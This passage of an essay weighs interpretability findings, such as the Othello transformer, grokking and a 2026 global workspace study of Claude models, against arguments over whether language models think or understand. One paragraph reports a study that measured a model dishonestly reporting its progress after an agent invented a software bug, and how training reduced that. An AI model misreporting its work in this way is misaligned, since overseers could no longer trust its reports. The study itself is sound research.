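Their results also show why labels aren't enough. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labelled examples.

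Neurons are easier to follow through training than autoencoder features. A neuron keeps the same position in the network at every checkpoint, so researchers can track it, as Cammarata did with "iy", without first training a crosscoder to match features across checkpoints.

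## How this research differs from the debate over whether language models think

Better measurements could in principle settle how many of a network's neurons people can interpret, but not whether a language model thinks, because that also depends on what thinking is. Two researchers could agree about every neuron in a model and still disagree about whether it thinks, if one counts any flexible use of information as thought and the other requires conscious experience.

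Researchers can explain what causes a language model's capabilities without settling whether it thinks. Someone certain that machines can't think can still accept that Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento by altering its features. But the research is relevant to the debate, because people on both sides appeal to how models work and how developers trained them.

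### "It only predicts the next token"

The most familiar argument against machine thought is that next-token prediction is a simple objective, so training on it must produce a simple process, and a simple process can't count as thought.

The objective is simple to write down but not necessarily simple to meet. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-token prediction on varied text includes many different tasks. For example, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. A model may complete it by a shortcut, but the objective doesn't prevent it from learning the logic.

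A simple objective does not imply a simple process. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) think that arguments from one to the other rest on misconceptions about optimisation. An objective determines which results score well, not how complicated the process behind them has to be. For example, natural selection produced the eye by favouring whatever reproduces, a similarly simple criterion.

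People sometimes make the more specific claim that models work by counting which words tend to follow which. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares this picture to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Blockhead seems intelligent because it has memorised a response to every input. Models do learn word statistics and keep using them, but most long prompts are new, so the model has no stored counts for them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, whereas a very large training set might contain 10¹³ tokens. Stored counts also can't explain the induction head, which works even on random tokens.

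The remaining claim is that a simple process can't count as thinking. Keller and Eisenmann describe three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr wanted to explain the mind: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Someone who knows a model's loss and hardware still knows little about the procedure the model has learned, which most circuit researchers are trying to find.

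Simplicity may even count in a model's favour. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Beckmann and Queloz note that the network usually becomes simpler when this happens, in the sense that it can be described more briefly. A pupil who replaces a memorised list of sums with a rule for addition also ends up with something simpler, and we would normally say that the pupil understands more.

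The argument therefore fails as a proof, which of course doesn't show that models think.

### Words without a world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a stronger sceptical case in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, however complex the system is. Keller and Eisenmann give an example in which a model receives the word "unhappiness" as the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Training can teach a model intricate patterns in such numbers. But if developers shuffled the numbering before training, the model would learn just as well, and nothing in the text would link any number to an unhappy person.

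In 2021, Bender and three co-authors added that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't mean to depict him, so any meaning in the picture comes from the people looking at it.

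One reply is that many models now learn from more than text. Some process images, and human feedback in post-training gives models a signal that depends on what people want. Grzankowski and colleagues find it plausible that models learn to represent people's intentions this way. This reply limits how many models the argument applies to, but it doesn't answer the claim about text alone.

The Othello transformer, which was never shown a board, is evidence against part of that claim. When researchers altered a disc in its internal representation of the board, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it had a working model of the board. A sceptic can still object that the model's activations match the board's structure without being about a board, since they would fit any game with the same structure. Whether this objection succeeds depends on one's theory of meaning.

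On some theories, a model's training history helps determine what its internal states represent. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection, which gives internal states functions. If a feature has the function of representing a bridge, its activation in response to something else is an error. Studies of training checkpoints would then provide evidence about what a feature means as well as where it came from. Cammarata's "iy" neuron, which took on new uses during training, would be a difficult case for such a theory.

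### Failures and causal history

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two common strategies for debunking claims that models have minds. One is to point to failures to generalise. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's, we suspect the student memorised the answers.

Ullman tried something similar on GPT-3.5 in 2023, as Keller and Eisenmann recount. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. The model passed tests like this one but often failed after small changes, such as making the bag transparent.

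A failure like this should lower our confidence, but Grzankowski and colleagues think a single failure is rarely decisive, because it may have another cause. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, forgetting that it was Noah.

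Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that stating such physical facts explicitly, for example that a person can see into a transparent bag, removed many of the errors. The models seem to have made these errors because they missed a fact about bags, rather than because they couldn't reason about beliefs. If so, they still have a gap in their physical knowledge, which Bender and Koller's argument would lead us to expect in a system that has never seen a bag.

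It is also unclear how closely a model must resemble a person to have beliefs. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a model without it has no beliefs, but on a very loose definition even a chess computer has some. More tests of behaviour won't settle which definition to use. Research on mechanisms can help answer the narrower question of whether a model's successes and failures come from the same process. If a model's circuit for the popcorn test used only the label, that would be evidence against the ability being tested, even if the model had passed every version so far.

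The other strategy appeals to causal history. In one version, training already explains the behaviour, so we don't need to suppose a mind as well. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the two explanations often don't compete. For example, we can explain why someone raised an arm by describing their neurons or by saying they wanted to ask a question. Grzankowski and colleagues also object, much as Millière and Buckner did, that "it predicts the next token" fits any output, whereas "it can track other people's beliefs" predicts success on tests that nobody has run yet.

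They accept that the two explanations plausibly do compete when a model reports feelings. The model was trained on a lot of text in which people describe their feelings, so it would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

In the other version, the model's history lacks something that thought requires, such as a body or real conversation. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that cognitive science hasn't established what thought requires. This is true, but it also makes it hard to show that a model meets the requirements.

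Their own view, modest inflationism, allows people to attribute beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense. A belief, for example, could be an internal state that has content and plays the right causal role. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They also treat people's readiness to see minds in chatbots as evidence about what words like "belief" mean, though weak enough to be overturned. I find this the least convincing part, because developers train these systems on human writing and then to be good assistants, so people would probably see minds in them whether or not they had any.

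### When a mechanism counts as understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that a model's internal mechanisms are directly relevant to whether it understands. They start from the view, common among philosophers, that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding that researchers might find by looking for such connections inside a network.

Conceptual understanding means connecting the many appearances of one thing. The main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. Such a large change shows what the feature can do, but is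 weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

State-of-the-world understanding means connecting these concepts into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco. The evidence that models do this comes from studies of factual recall and, for facts that change, from the Othello transformer. Principled understanding means finding a rule that unifies many facts, as networks seem to do in grokking. The best-known cases of grokking involve small networks and artificial tasks, so it is less clear how often large language models do this.

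A model can have all of these and still use crude methods alongside them. The Othello transformer seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough once few squares are empty. Beckmann and Queloz therefore suggest asking which mechanism produced a particular answer instead of whether language models in general understand. This matters in practice because a model that answers one question by a sound method may answer the next by a shortcut.

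Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion depends on how they define understanding. Someone who believes that understanding requires conscious experience could accept all of this evidence and still deny that any model understands anything. But Beckmann and Queloz say what they would count as understanding, so an experiment could prove them wrong about a given model.

### One finding, several conclusions

A study Anthropic published in July 2026 shows how the two questions differ. It draws on global workspace theory, in which most brain processes run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts adjusting your posture with planning a shopping trip. You can describe and control the plan, but you make most posture adjustments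 without noticing.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The derivatives measure how a small change in h_ℓ,t would alter h_final,t′. Averaging them over positions and 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one text. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the usual unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens. Each token also has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for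 the activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions.

In one experiment, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions. An activation with 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would then have 0.5 and 4, with everything outside those two directions unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

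They also gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
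| Say whether the passage changes language (with a French sentence added) | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently represents the language in more than one way, and the swap affects only some of its uses. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every position also affected some tasks much more than others. When the researchers did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions like the spider one fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working.

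A version of the model that hadn't been through post-training already had a J-space, so next-token training is enough to produce one. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when in training it appears, or what causes information to enter it. But they did change its contents by training Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They then tested the model, without interrupting it, on reporting its progress after an agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement seems to depend on those directions.

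The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that certain positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their improved version mostly discards these gradients and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One expert, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked with two junior researchers to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced what Nanda regards as the core claims, but the arithmetic and poetry tests failed. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, possibly because the questions were too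 easy.

These are all claims about what happens inside the models. The conclusions about consciousness differ much more:

- Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space has several functions of conscious access, meaning that its contents are available for report and reasoning. They take no position on subjective experience.
- Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, hold that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something. They think Claude has many of the ingredients that, on such a view, point to some degree of consciousness. They also note that it lacks a body and any lasting memory of events.
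- Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that some representations are available in this way. They are less sure that these form a single workspace, and highly uncertain about experience, which might require living cells or a body.
- Nanda is persuaded that the models have a kind of working memory, has no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace, and says the paper didn't much change his view on consciousness.

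Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent commentary, also says that calling the affected route "conscious" would be premature.

None of them disputes that the spider swap changed the answer. Dehaene and Naccache disagree with Butlin and his co-authors mainly about whether consciousness is anything more than the availability of information for report and reasoning, and no further swap could resolve that. Experiments can still matter to someone who already accepts a theory. For example, Dehaene and Naccache expected a real workspace to settle on one reading of an ambiguous input. When Gurnee and colleagues blended the vectors for two countries, early layers represented the blend, while later layers switched sharply to one country or the other.

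When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions while models described their own stream of consciousness, the descriptions became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. A more modest explanation than the models losing an experience is that these directions help them write about experience, whoever is supposed to be having it.

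### What each side should concede

People who deny that models think should give up the claims about mechanisms that experiments have refuted. Models don't merely look up stored text, and some use intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. People can still hold that real thought needs experience or contact with the world, but they have to defend that requirement directly instead of relying on "it's only statistics".

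A mechanism supports the view that models think only together with a definition of thinking, which people who hold that view also have to defend. A finding about one task may not generalise to the whole model, since the next answer may come from a shortcut. It helps to say in advance which findings would count. Butlin and his co-authors do this for the workspace theory, which they say requires specialised modules, a shared workspace with limited capacity, broadcast to every module, and selection that depends on what the workspace already contains. They point out that Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the models have such modules.

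### Words that carry an answer

Researchers often use words like "plans", "knows" and "thinks" because the alternatives are long-winded, but readers may infer more from these words than the experiments support. For example, whether the rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed planning depends on whether one defines planning as strictly as Hanna and Ameisen do.

The word "automatic" causes a subtler problem in the workspace study. Gurnee and colleagues report that automatic tasks don't need the J-space, but they also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space. The finding would then be true whatever the experiments showed. They admit that the resulting division only partly matches the human one.

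They also found that the lens ranked "damn" high after a model failed to keep a forbidden topic out of its J-space. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that this resembles the way people monitor their own errors, a reasonable hypothesis that needs its own tests. Calling it annoyance would add an untested claim about feeling to an observation about token rankings.

Researchers can use these words if they say what evidence would show that a word doesn't apply. They could say, for example, that a model "knows" a fact if it answers correctly however they phrase the question, and if altering the stored fact changes all of those answers. A reader who thinks that knowledge requires a mind can then reject the word and still accept the result. Sceptical wording needs the same care. In "it only predicts the next token", the word "only" implies that nothing else of interest happens inside the model, which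 is what the sceptic has to show.
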